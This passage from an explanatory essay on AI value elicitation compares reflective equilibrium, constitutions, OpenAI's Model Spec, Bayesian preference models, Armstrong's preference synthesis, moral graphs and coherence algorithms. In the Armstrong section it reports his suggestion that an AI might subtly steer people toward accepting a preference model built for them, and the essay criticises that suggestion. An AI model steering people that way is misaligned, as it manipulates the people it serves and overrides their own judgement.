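Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into behaving badly, supplies the counterexamples.

In this scheme, a constitution both contains the principles and serves as a background theory for testing them. These roles conflict, because a background theory should have support that doesn't come from the principles it tests. Brophy concedes that, for the model, a constitution is a set of instructions from its designers rather than an independently verified theory.

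Brophy's main complaint is that present methods seldom use cases to revise principles. When a model's answer conflicts with the constitution, developers retrain the model and leave the constitution as it was. The model may come to apply a principle differently, much as the US Supreme Court can reinterpret the Constitution without amending it. If a constitution forbade any discussion of dangerous doses, a model following it would refuse to tell a nurse how much of a painkiller would harm a patient. In reflective equilibrium, the fact that refusing seems wrong would count as evidence against the principle.

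Brophy proposes that developers draft a constitution of principles from expert advice, public input and documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, then ask a varied group of people to judge specific cases. They would examine both the principles and the judgements in light of ethical theory, law and research on bias, and revise whichever is less well supported. An automatic score could flag persistent contradictions and prompt people to review the constitution. Brophy offers this as a conceptual case study, so there is no evidence yet that it would produce better principles.

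Developers would still do the revising, while annotators like Dana only supply judgements. Brophy accepts that the designers do the reflecting and mostly aim at safe behaviour rather than justified belief. If they discard Dana's choice because it clashes with a principle, the remaining judgements may be coherent even though Dana hasn't changed her mind.

Philosophers have tried to involve the public more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of social disadvantage in which Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit discussed their theory with the people they interviewed and changed it in response. Alice Baderin thinks this expects too much theorising from the public. She would collect only people's judgements about cases and leave the principles to philosophers, which is similar to the division of labour in AI training.

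### OpenAI's five values

Since Brophy's article, two leading companies have rewritten their principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced what the company calls "a holistic document", which explains the reasons behind its guidance. Then, on October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains what OpenAI means by each:

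- **Faithfulness to human intent** is the foundation, and means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- **Harm minimisation** covers firm safety limits and attention to the foreseeable effects of an action.
- **Honesty and transparency** require the model to be truthful about its knowledge, its actions and its doubts.
- **Human agency** means making people better able to understand things and decide for themselves.
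- **Care** includes considering the people affected, respecting relevant norms and doing dependable work.

OpenAI wrote the Model Spec itself and did not elicit it from the public, though it has sought some outside views. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people and a wish for much broader input in future. After publishing the new version, OpenAI asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. But inviting comments on finished principles is very different from deriving the principles from people's judgements. OpenAI doesn't present the Spec as a complete morality either. It said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it did not want to rule on moral questions at a very broad level.

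The rewrite is still a useful example because OpenAI restructured the whole document instead of patching one rule at a time. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI said it did this because its models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. In Rawls's terms, a change in background beliefs about what models can do led the company to rework its principles. Brophy asked for something slightly different, a process in which troubling cases could force a change.

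A new structure doesn't have to mean new commitments, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them philosophically similar. The absolute prohibitions hadn't changed, and the order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users hadn't fundamentally changed. But OpenAI did remove sections asking the model to love humanity and to be curious, as part of cutting back its style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. The disagreement suggests that revising everything at once risks dropping a commitment because of how someone classified it, without anyone having argued that it was wrong.

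Mowshowitz also observes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. Such examples are little help with a problem like Dana's, where the most honest reply differs from the most caring one and the model has to trade off the two values. Even a better text wouldn't be enough, since OpenAI has admitted, Constantin reports, that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

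In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might feel after more thought, and to point out, for example, that they may regret sending an angry email. But the model must not treat its prediction of what someone would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. By that standard, an assistant could show Dana that her rule clashes with her choice about the story, but it couldn't work out her equilibrium for her and act on it.

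### Biased judgements in, biased principles out

Critics of reflective equilibrium have long argued that people who start with prejudices will only make those prejudices more consistent. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, sums up the worry as "garbage in – garbage out". The philosopher Richard Brandt pointed out that being confident of a moral belief gives us no reason to think it credible. Peter Singer gave the example of a runaway trolley that will kill several people. Most people accept diverting it so that it kills one person instead, but recoil from pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. Singer suggests that we evolved to react strongly to violence at close quarters, which was possible throughout human evolution, and that the closeness has no moral importance.

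Defenders reply that the wide form can take such findings into account. Someone who accepts Singer's explanation can treat it as a background theory and give their reaction to the footbridge less weight. Freivogel adds evidence from simulations, in which a formal version of the method did better than deliberately conservative procedures, but only when it gave a lot of weight to virtues such as simplicity and scope.

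These replies only help a person who comes across the right theory and takes it seriously. Piecewise elicitation faces the same objection, since it records biased answers as faithfully as any others. But holistic revision has its own risk, because people can resolve a conflict by giving up the wrong commitment. Suppose an annotator marks down replies written in a regional dialect, while also believing that dialect has nothing to do with quality. On noticing the conflict, they might drop the habit, or they might decide that dialect does matter and start marking down other things for the same reason. The bias would not have spread this way if their answers had been kept separate.

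### More than one equilibrium

Dana can make her three commitments consistent in at least two ways. She can keep both of her choices and limit her rule to work that matters, or keep the rule and withdraw her choice about the story. Rawls accepted that one person might have several equilibria, and that which one they reach might depend on where they started or how their reflection went. When two people reach different equilibria, T. M. Scanlon advises tracing their reasoning back to where it diverged and asking who made the better decision there. If neither made a mistake, he calls both views justified. Brophy would compare rival equilibria by how much they explain and how simple they are, as scientists compare theories, but people can disagree about how much simplicity should count.

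A philosopher can leave the tie unresolved, but Dana's assistant has to reply to her next story. The obvious solution is to ask her. When only two candidates remain, a single question can separate them, so the piecewise method is useful for breaking ties.

Asking Dana more questions won't settle a disagreement between Dana and someone else. In his later work, Rawls hoped that people with different religions and philosophies could accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons. That may be possible for some principles of AI behaviour, but it is tempting to announce agreement too early. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, thinks language models could help people compare principles and find inconsistent judgements, but warns that the models may write polished reconciliations of views that remain opposed.

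### Does the method permit too much?

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that reflective equilibrium isn't enough, because someone who sincerely believed that killing at random was a duty could, it seems, bring the rest of their views into line with that belief. Scanlon answers that we can agree that a person followed the method conscientiously without agreeing that their conclusions are justified, or even that the person is justified in holding them. Even if this answer satisfies philosophers, a designer still has to decide what the system will do for such a person. OpenAI's solution is to set firm boundaries that it can revise but users can't, whatever equilibrium they reach.

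Singer and Raz object instead that the method is almost empty, because its defenders treat any criticism of it as one more thing to consider and carry on. Scanlon grants that this is largely correct, but insists that the method does forbid people from treating any class of judgements as justified in advance or leaving any class out. Both prohibitions have some force in elicitation. An interviewer who doesn't let people revise their early answers treats those answers as justified in advance, and standard RLHF leaves out general principles such as Dana's rule. But the method doesn't specify which commitment should give way when commitments conflict, and formal models of coherence are meant to fill that gap.

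### Too many commitments to survey

Fifty commitments make 1,225 pairs. At ten seconds a pair, Dana would need almost three and a half hours to check them all, and she would miss every conflict like the one between apples, prunes and pears, which appears only when all three preferences are considered together. Checking all 19,600 sets of three at the same rate would take more than 54 hours, and she would have to check some of them again after any revision.

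The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the pure form of the method "impossibly demanding", and the method's defenders mostly agree. Rawls compared his own theory with only a few familiar alternatives, which he said brought him closer to the ideal but not all the way. Brophy would accept an equilibrium that is good enough for now and use software to help find inconsistencies. Dana could follow Baumberger and Brun by examining candour and kindness together while taking her views on privacy for granted.

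These replies are sensible, but they remove much of the contrast with piecewise elicitation. In any one session, most of Dana's commitments would stay as they were, and the main difference would be that she could come back to them later. Someone would also have to choose which few she considered together, and that choice could affect the outcome. She may decide that her rule is too strict if the interviewer puts it next to the story she wrote for fun, but keep it if the interviewer reminds her of a friend whose flattery once led her into a bad decision.

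## Asking single questions while revising the whole model

In the mixed position, the person answers simple questions one at a time, and the system updates its whole model of that person after each answer. This division of work suits both sides, since Dana can't survey fifty commitments in an evening but software can recheck fifty predictions in an instant. Dana's earlier answers stay on record, but the system can change what it infers from them in light of later ones.

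### What one answer changes

Suppose a system is considering two hypotheses about Dana. Either she generally puts candour above kindness, or she generally puts kindness above candour. It starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. Then it shows her two replies about her job application, and she picks the blunt one. The candour hypothesis gave that choice a probability of 0.9, and the kindness hypothesis gave it 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the candour hypothesis is

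(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

Now take a comparison that the system never shows her, between a blunt and a gentle reply about a toast for her sister's wedding. The candour hypothesis predicts that she would pick the blunt reply with probability 0.8, and the kindness hypothesis says 0.2. Before she answered anything, the system's overall prediction was 0.5. It is now

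0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

Her answer about the application has changed a prediction about toasts, although nobody asked her about them. A system with a separate rule for each topic would have left that prediction at 0.5.

The arithmetic gets longer with more hypotheses but works the same way. It also helps if Dana can see what the system has concluded. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) sums up each person in a short text describing the values that would explain their ratings. If Dana's profile described her as always putting candour first, she could object to that description without going back over her ratings.

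### Why the order of the answers drops out

Dana next picks the gentle reply about her story. This choice had a probability of 0.2 under the candour hypothesis and 0.6 under the kindness hypothesis, so the probability of the candour hypothesis falls from 0.75 back to 0.5. The order of her two answers doesn't affect this result. Had she answered about the story first, the probability would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, and her answer about the application would then have raised it to 0.5.

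This is easier to see with odds. The application answer multiplies the odds in favour of candour by 0.9/0.3, which is 3, and the story answer multiplies them by 0.2/0.6, which is 1/3. The product is the same in any order, so if the questions and answers are fixed, the final probabilities can't depend on the order. This holds even if the answers aren't independent of each other, as long as each hypothesis gives the whole set of answers the same probability regardless of their order.

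If the system closed each question after one answer, the order of the questions would matter again, as it did when Dana's story came before her rule. But order can also matter when every question stays open, most obviously because it can affect the person's answers. Dana might choose differently about her story if she has just been thinking about her job application.

The system may also choose each question based on the last answer, as in active learning. Two interviews that begin differently can then produce different sets of answers. Bayes' rule handles either set correctly, but the two sets are different evidence and may support different conclusions.

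Approximate training can also make the result depend on the order of the answers. Large models adjust their parameters a little at a time rather than storing a probability for every hypothesis, and the latest adjustment can count for too much. A crude learner might score Dana's taste for bluntness from 0 (gentle) to 1 (blunt), start at 0.5, and move halfway towards each answer. A blunt choice followed by a gentle one takes the score to 0.75 and then 0.375. The reverse order takes it to 0.25 and then 0.625. Developers can reduce this effect by shuffling the answers and going through them several times.

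The order-independence result and the figures 0.9 and 0.3 assume that Dana's values don't change while she answers. If the question about her application makes her care more about candour, her next answer will reflect slightly different values, and the system will blend the old values with the new. A designer could add hypotheses in which her values change partway through, but then the order of her answers would matter, as it should, because it would be evidence about when her values changed.

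The system can also revise only the hypotheses its designer gave it. After Dana's two answers, the probability of each general rule is back at 0.5. Suppose the system had also included the hypothesis that she wants bluntness when the stakes are high, and that this hypothesis gave each of her choices a probability of 0.9. If all three hypotheses had started at one third, the stakes hypothesis would now be at 0.69. Without it, the system would keep weighing two general rules, neither of which describes her.

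### Armstrong's plan for a single utility function

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed building a complete model of a person's preferences from small pieces. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI does most of the work of inferring what people want but its designers have to supply the right assumptions.

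The pieces are partial preferences, each of which compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Armstrong looks for these in people's mental models because behaviour alone can't show what someone wants. If Dana reads her email during dinner, she may care more about work than about the people she's eating with, or she may care more about them but lack self-control. Each partial preference also has a weight for how strongly the person holds it.

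The system asks short hypothetical questions to find partial preferences. Armstrong worries that asking about a preference can create it, especially after a long build-up, so the questions should stay close to the person's ordinary state of mind. Answers about very strange situations count for less. Armstrong wants simple questions to avoid influencing people, whereas defenders of piecewise elicitation usually want them to spare people effort.

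Next, the system groups similar partial preferences and extends them to cases the person has never considered. A fear of one dark alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft. The system then puts the extended preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight, and adds them up. Armstrong expects most contradictions to end in compromise at this stage, because some option usually satisfies both preferences fairly well.

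People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. These raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. Suppose Dana's wish for gentle comments on her stories has a weight of 3 and her wish for blunt ones has a weight of 2. She also wants to be able to take criticism. If that halves the weight of her wish for gentle comments to 1.5, she gets blunt ones. If she wanted it less, the weight might fall only to 2.5, and she would still get gentle comments.

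Preferences about the synthesis itself, such as a preference that simple preferences should count for more, are on higher levels. Armstrong lets a preference refer only to those on levels below it. Otherwise, a preference that all simple preferences should count for less would also reduce its own weight, because it is simple.

The result is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. Armstrong doesn't claim that people already have one. Building one is useful in practice because utility functions are easier to carry over to new situations, and an AI that modifies itself is less likely to drift away from one.

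Armstrong says this isn't reflective equilibrium, because the function represents what a person prefers now, including how they would like to change. A selfish person who is content to be selfish gets a selfish function. Armstrong also expects that most people would disagree if a machine told them what they really want. One remedy is to involve them in constructing the function. Armstrong also suggested that, if the function seemed safe enough, the AI might subtly steer people towards accepting it, though that would bring back the influence that the short questions keep out.

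### Combining preferences from the top down

Armstrong's procedure combines the highest level of preferences first, then uses the result to decide how to combine the level below. Charlie Steiner, who shares Armstrong's general aim, criticised this in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* because the procedure has no explicit model of the person to keep the levels consistent. It splits the job among what Steiner calls "amnesiac single-shot modules". This would be fine if people gave reliable advice about how to combine their preferences, but Steiner thinks they often say things that would be disastrous if a system acted on them.

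Suppose Dana declares that her principles should always overrule her particular choices. A top-down system adopts this rule first, so her principle about never softening the truth rules out her choice of the gentle reply about her story before the system reaches it. A system with one joint model could treat the declaration as another piece of evidence. If she then made twenty choices that went against her principles, it would conclude that she didn't fully mean the declaration.

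So Armstrong's plan collects the whole range of a person's preferences but combines them partly piece by piece. A strong particular preference can survive a conflict with a weak general one, but it can't lead the system to revise the general one, as it could in reflective equilibrium.

Steiner also points out a difficulty with joint models. If developers train a system only to predict what people do, it may predict best by describing people as biological machinery, and that description would not include candour or kindness. Developers have to make the system describe people at a level where their values are visible, and Steiner thinks researchers don't yet know how to specify that level.

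A commenter on Steiner's post suggested applying the active learner's method to whole theories of a person, by inventing cases where the theories predict different answers and asking the person about them. Steiner doubted this would be enough, because people contradict themselves about unfamiliar cases and have too little time to think them through.

### When concepts come apart

Armstrong's later work is close to the commenter's suggestion. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, explains it with pictures of faces. In the training pictures, every smiling person has the word "happy" written across the image, and every unsmiling person has "sad". These pictures don't determine whether a system that learns to produce "happy" pictures should aim for the smile or the word. The difference doesn't matter until the system gains the ability to change the words.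 It can then put "happy" on an unsmiling face, so its goal becomes ambiguous.

Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the features someone used to define a goal stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation is the task of extending the goal to situations where this happens. In the benchmark that Armstrong's company published, the system should notice the change and produce several candidate goals, such as one based on smiles and one based on words, so that a person can choose between them.

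Something similar could happen to Dana. Perhaps every blunt reply she has liked was also detailed, so a system that learned from her choices never had to separate the two. Once a new assistant can be blunt in a single line, it matters whether she liked the bluntness or the detail, and the system can settle that with one question. Asking it before the new assistant arrived would have wasted her time.

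Most ambiguities never matter, so a system has to choose which ones to ask about. New data helps, even when it is unlabelled, because it shows which features no longer occur together. Armstrong gives the example of a system that learns to tell a picture of one zero above another from a picture of one "1" above another. It could rely on the top digit, the bottom digit, or any of hundreds of curves and strokes. If it later sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom.

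When asking isn't possible, Armstrong suggests a cautious mixture of the candidates, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose two readings of Dana's values score one plan at 9 and 1, and another plan at 5 and 5. Adding the scores gives 10 for both plans. Adding their natural logarithms gives about 2.2 for the first plan and 3.2 for the second, so the system picks the second plan, which is decent on both readings.

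Mixing the readings fails if they are opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined someone who wants a high bank balance, and a rival reading in which they want a low one after a certain date. Armstrong would ignore sudden reversals unless the person's behaviour hinted at one. That seems right for bank balances, but it depends on judging which changes are relevant, and the system would have to learn to do that too.

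Armstrong wants the whole process to look, in retrospect, like Bayesian updating. The system should learn more about what its goal was all along, rather than have one goal replaced with another. Armstrong says that whether this works for human values is mostly a matter for experiment.

### Building a moral graph

Moral graph elicitation, the method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), also starts from simple questions. The Bayesian learner assumes that people stay as they are, but Klingefjord et al. assume that people's values improve as they learn what matters to them, and ask which changes count as improvements.

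The definition of a value used here comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A value is a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that isn't merely a means to something else. If you are picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, you may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects a value.

An interview turns such criteria into a values card. Participants choose a difficult request to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. GPT-4 then asks what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answers with a slogan, it asks what good the slogan is meant to protect, when they have lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so, and what they or that person paid attention to. Finally, it writes a card with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to, which the participant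 can edit.

The cards separate values that share a name. Klingefjord and colleagues show three that might all be called "honesty". One is about matching claims to the evidence, another is about noticing how the listener might misunderstand, and the third is about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. Dana's "candour" could be any of them, and comparing two replies might not reveal which.

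Participants then make the judgements that link the cards. They read three short stories, written by GPT-4, about someone who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another, and say whether the person became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" for a particular context: once someone has learned to choose by the new value, they no longer need the old one, because the new one captures what was important about it or balances it against other concerns. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that would suit Dana, in which respect for the person you are talking to may explain when honesty should come before tact and when tact should come first.

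If most participants agree that one value is wiser than another in a context, the graph gets an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, then finds the leading values. It gives a value more credit for beating a highly ranked value than for beating a low-ranked one.

Suppose people judge that plain speaking is wiser than sparing feelings, and that respect is wiser than plain speaking. With PageRank's usual settings, each value in this example scores 0.15, plus 85% of the score of the value it was judged wiser than, if there is one. Sparing feelings scores 0.15, plain speaking 0.28 and respect 0.39. Respect scores highest although it won only one comparison, the same number as plain speaking. As in the Bayesian example, simple local answers also determine how two values rank against each other when nobody compared them directly,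 in this case respect and sparing feelings.

### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people who represented the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The requests concerned abortion, a child who refused to do homework, and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes. Ninety-seven percent of participants arrived at a values card, including some who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 values and 100 arrows.

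Participants mostly liked the experience. The figure for clearer thinking comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, which an OpenAI grant paid for. The other figures come from Klingefjord and colleagues.

| What participants agreed with | Share |
|---|---|
| The process represented them well | 89.1% |
| Their own value had a fair place in the graph | 89% |
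| They gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| The process clarified their thinking | 71% |
| They learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

Participants saw their own value beside two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and 89% said its position was fair. Edelman and colleagues later wrote that 89% found both the process and its output fair. The question can't support a claim that broad, because participants may think their own value is fairly placed without having any view of the other 84 values.

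The graph contained only one small cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the starting value. This is encouraging, but a cycle had few places to appear, because 100 arrows cover fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of 85 values. In about 4% of cases, the researchers found a conflict that no balancing value resolved, and left it out.

Klingefjord and colleagues also looked for signs that the method brings out expertise. They found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in these conversations, appearing in 22% of them. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. They had hoped for this result, but it concerns a single value from about 13 conversations.

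Their test of whether values carry over to new situations is less convincing. Participants chose cards that other people had written about a different request almost exactly as often as cards about their own request (38.3% versus 38.2%). But the cards offered were those most similar to each participant's own value, so participants may simply have recognised ideas like theirs.

### What the graph leaves fixed

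PageRank recalculates every score when a new arrow arrives, so the ranking is holistic, but the judgements behind it are not, because nobody goes back to tell a participant that their three verdicts fit badly with each other or with their card. If the arrows form a cycle, the method includes no rule for choosing which judgement to set aside. In the trial, the researchers ignored the arrows in the cycle. They suggest that other cycles may require a vote or separate models for different people.

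The stories are another weak point. GPT-4 writes each one to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. A simple check would be to write a story for each direction and show the two stories to separate groups of participants. If majorities approved of both, the arrows would reflect how persuasive GPT-4's stories are.

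The order in which people express values can also affect the scores, even though PageRank gives the same scores for the same arrows in any order. GPT-4 wrote new stories during the trial from the cards that existed so far, so a value expressed on the last day had less chance to win comparisons than one expressed on the first.

### From the graph to a trained model

Klingefjord and colleagues produced the graph but left training a model for later. For that next step, a project page on Manifund, a site where donors fund research, promised an open dataset, a fine-tuned model and a paper. The Meaning Alignment Institute has since released a small model, which its *WiseLLama-8B* describes as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on conversations about values. The conversations were synthetic, so the model tests whether values in this format can guide a model's replies, but provides little evidence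 on whether the judgements of 500 Americans would guide them well.

The Meaning Alignment Institute has moved on to broader questions, including how markets might serve people's values after advanced AI arrives and, in February 2026, what Claude's new constitution means for a model's integrity. *Full-Stack Alignment* uses the moral graph as its worked example of a richer way to represent values, one that records what a value is for and how it relates to others. Edelman and colleagues call this family of approaches "still mostly theoretical" and say it is an open question whether moral graphs can work for larger and more diverse populations.

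They also point out that a system could ask about infinitely many comparisons, and that choosing a few already requires a theory of what values are. This applies to every version of the mixed position. To find out whether someone values integrity, you have to know that it shows up when telling the truth would be unkind, or when a promise becomes hard to keep. If the designer of Dana's assistant had never thought that candour and kindness could conflict, the system might never have asked her to choose between them, and it would have had nothing to revise.

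## How coherence can be defined and computed

In reflective equilibrium, Dana adjusts her commitments until they fit together, but the philosophers who developed the method never said exactly how to measure fit. In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997), the philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt proposed a definition that a computer can work with, in which the best overall fit is the one with the highest score.

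### Elements, constraints and weights

The model starts with elements, which can be judgements, principles or anything else a person might accept or reject. A positive constraint links two elements that belong together, such as a principle and a judgement that follows from it. A negative constraint links two that compete, such as rival principles. Each constraint has a numerical weight that represents its strength.

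Solving the problem means putting every element into one of two sets, A for accepted and R for rejected. A split satisfies a positive constraint if both elements end up in the same set, and a negative constraint if they end up in different sets. The score is

W = total weight of the constraints that the split satisfies

and the most coherent split is the one with the greatest W. No constraint is absolute, since a split that violates one just loses its weight. It may seem odd that rejecting two elements satisfies a positive constraint between them. But if Dana gives up a principle along with the judgement it supported, she has no mismatch left to explain.

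Thagard and Verbeurgt apply this scheme to about a dozen problems, including how people interpret ambiguous pictures and how judges make sense of past rulings. In ethics, the elements are principles and particular judgements. The background theories of wide reflective equilibrium can also be elements, such as beliefs about human nature linked to moral principles.

Constraints link only two elements at a time, so they can't represent some conflicts, such as a circle of preferences among apples, prunes and pears. Negative constraints between each pair of these preferences would wrongly penalise someone for holding just two of the three. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge this gap and say that constraints on three or more elements are very difficult to compute with.

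### How much a judgement counts on its own

Thagard and Verbeurgt call a problem pure if only the links affect W. In a pure problem, if Dana rejected everything she accepts and accepted everything she rejects, W would stay the same, because the swap wouldn't change which elements are in the same set. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025), in *Coherence*, a textbook chapter on the model, point out that you could come to believe that the Moon is made of cheese and that Amsterdam is not the Dutch capital, reverse all your other beliefs too, and be exactly as coherent as before.

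There are two ways to break this symmetry. In a foundational problem, the modeller picks some favoured elements, and every split must accept them. In a discriminating problem, accepting a favoured element adds weight to W, but a split can still reject it if doing so adds more weight elsewhere.

An interviewer who never reopens Dana's answers has in effect set up a foundational problem, in which the answers are fixed and only the principles can change. Elgin would let initially plausible commitments keep some weight, which calls for a discriminating problem. DePaul's view is closer to a pure problem.

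### Two principles and two judgements

Thagard and Verbeurgt illustrate the model with four elements and four constraints. If all four constraints have equal weight, several splits tie for first place, including one that accepts both rival principles. The version here adds weights to break the tie, and uses these elements:

- **The stakes principle:** kindness comes first when little is at stake, and candour comes first when a lot is.
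- **The strangers principle:** candour comes first in anything that strangers will read.
- **The story judgement:** the gentle reply about Dana's story was right.
- **The application judgement:** the blunt reply about her job application was right.

The stakes principle supports both judgements. The strangers principle supports only the judgement about the application, and does not apply to a story that only friends will see. The principles are rivals because they give different reasons for the same choice and lead to different conclusions in new cases, such as a poem that Dana posts on a public forum for fun. The two judgements are favoured elements, so accepting each one adds 1 to W.

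| What a split can satisfy | Weight | Accept stakes principle and both judgements | Accept strangers principle and both judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of the two principles | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stakes principle with story judgement | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stakes principle with application judgement | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strangers principle with application judgement | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accept story judgement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
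| Accept application judgement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **W** | **8** | **7** | **6** |

In the best split, Dana accepts the stakes principle and both judgements, which gives a W of 7. No split scores 8, because the application judgement has a positive link to both principles and can't match both when Dana accepts only one of them.

Suppose Dana has settled on the strangers principle and both judgements, and now tries changing one thing at a time:

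| Single change | New W |
|---|---|
| Also accept the stakes principle | 5 |
| Drop the strangers principle | 2 |
| Drop the application judgement | 5 |
| Drop the story judgement | 6 |

None of these raises W above 6. Dropping the story judgement leaves W at 6, but the next change would either lower W or bring the judgement back. Dana is at a local optimum, a state that no small change improves. To reach 7, she has to swap one principle for the other in a single step. If she took two steps, she would hold both principles or neither after the first, and so fail to satisfy the heaviest constraint.

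This is a problem for a simple compromise between the two approaches, in which an interviewer leaves all of Dana's answers open and asks, one at a time, whether changing each would make her views fit together better. She could answer correctly every time and still never find the better position.

### Five ways to search

Thagard and Verbeurgt compare five algorithms for finding a coherent split. For Dana's example, they would work like this:

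| Algorithm | How it handles the elements | Earlier decisions | W for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Compares every split | No early decisions | 7 |
| Incremental | Places one at a time | Closed | 7 or 6, depending on the order |
| Connectionist | Adjusts all at once, by degrees | Open | 7 |
| Greedy | Moves one at a time | Open | 7 or 6, depending on the starting point |
| Semidefinite programming | Arranges all together, then splits | No early decisions | At least 6.15 on average |

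Only the incremental algorithm is fully piecewise. The greedy algorithm changes one element at a time, as a piecewise interviewer would, but it can reverse any earlier decision and evaluates each change by its effect on total coherence.

**Exhaustive search** always finds the best split, but the number of splits doubles with each new element. Four elements have 16 splits, and fifty have about 10¹⁵, which a computer checking a billion splits a second would finish in 13 days. A hundred elements have about 10³⁰, which would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

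**The incremental algorithm** takes the elements in some order and accepts or rejects each one, choosing whichever adds more weight given the elements already placed. Suppose it accepts on ties and starts with the strangers principle. Nothing else has been placed, so the options tie and it accepts. Next, rejecting the stakes principle adds 3 and accepting it adds nothing, so the algorithm puts it in R. Accepting the story judgement adds 1 for the favoured element, and rejecting it adds 1 for matching the rejected stakes principle, so the algorithm accepts it on the tie. Finally, accepting the application judgement adds 2 and rejecting it adds 1, so the algorithm accepts it and finishes with W at 6.

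In all 24 possible orders of the four elements, the principle that comes up first wins, so half the orders end at 7 and half at 6. The tie rule also matters. Thagard and Verbeurgt's rule, as written, rejects an element when there is a tie, but in discussing the example they assume that a principle with nothing before it is accepted. They don't recommend the algorithm, though they suspect that limits on attention and memory may lead people to reason somewhat like this.

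**The connectionist algorithm** turns each element into a unit in a small neural network, with an activation between −1 and 1. Linked units push each other towards the same sign if the constraint is positive and towards opposite signs if it is negative. At each step, a unit's input is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of the link. One common rule for updating all the units at once is

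new activation = 0.95 × old activation + input × (1 − old activation)

when the input is positive. When it is negative, the last bracket becomes (old activation + 1). The network repeats this until the activations stop changing, and accepts every element whose activation is above zero.

Suppose the links in Dana's network have a strength of 0.1 per unit of weight, and the two favoured judgements receive an extra input of 0.1 at every step. All four units start at 0.01. After one update, the judgements have risen to about 0.11, while the principles are still near 0.01. From then on, two active judgements support the stakes principle and only one supports the strangers principle. The network settles on the best split, with the stakes principle at 0.31 and the strangers principle below zero after eight updates.

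These networks have done well in practice. Thagard's program ECHO modelled more than a dozen cases from legal reasoning and the history of science, some with over 150 propositions, and always settled within 200 updates. But a network isn't guaranteed to settle, and if it does, it may settle on a local optimum.

**The greedy algorithm** starts from a random split and keeps moving whichever element raises W the most, until no single move raises it. From half of the 16 possible starting points it reaches the best split, where W is 7, and from the other half it gets stuck at 6. Rerunning it from new random splits takes little computation, and the chance that ten runs all miss the best split is only about one in a thousand. A larger network can have many more local optima, though, so restarting may help much less.

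### Why nobody has a fast exact method

Suppose a manager knows which pairs of employees dislike each other and wants to form two teams that separate as many of these pairs as possible. Computer scientists call this problem MAX CUT. It is a special case of the coherence problem in which every constraint is negative and has a weight of 1, so W is the number of separated pairs. Any fast method for maximising coherence would therefore also solve MAX CUT fast. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube, which is known as polynomial time.

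MAX CUT is one of tens of thousands of problems called NP-complete. Another is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in the Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that these problems are equivalent, so either all of them have a fast solution or none do. Whether a fast solution exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, though Fortnow firmly believes that none exists. The coherence problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every NP-complete problem.

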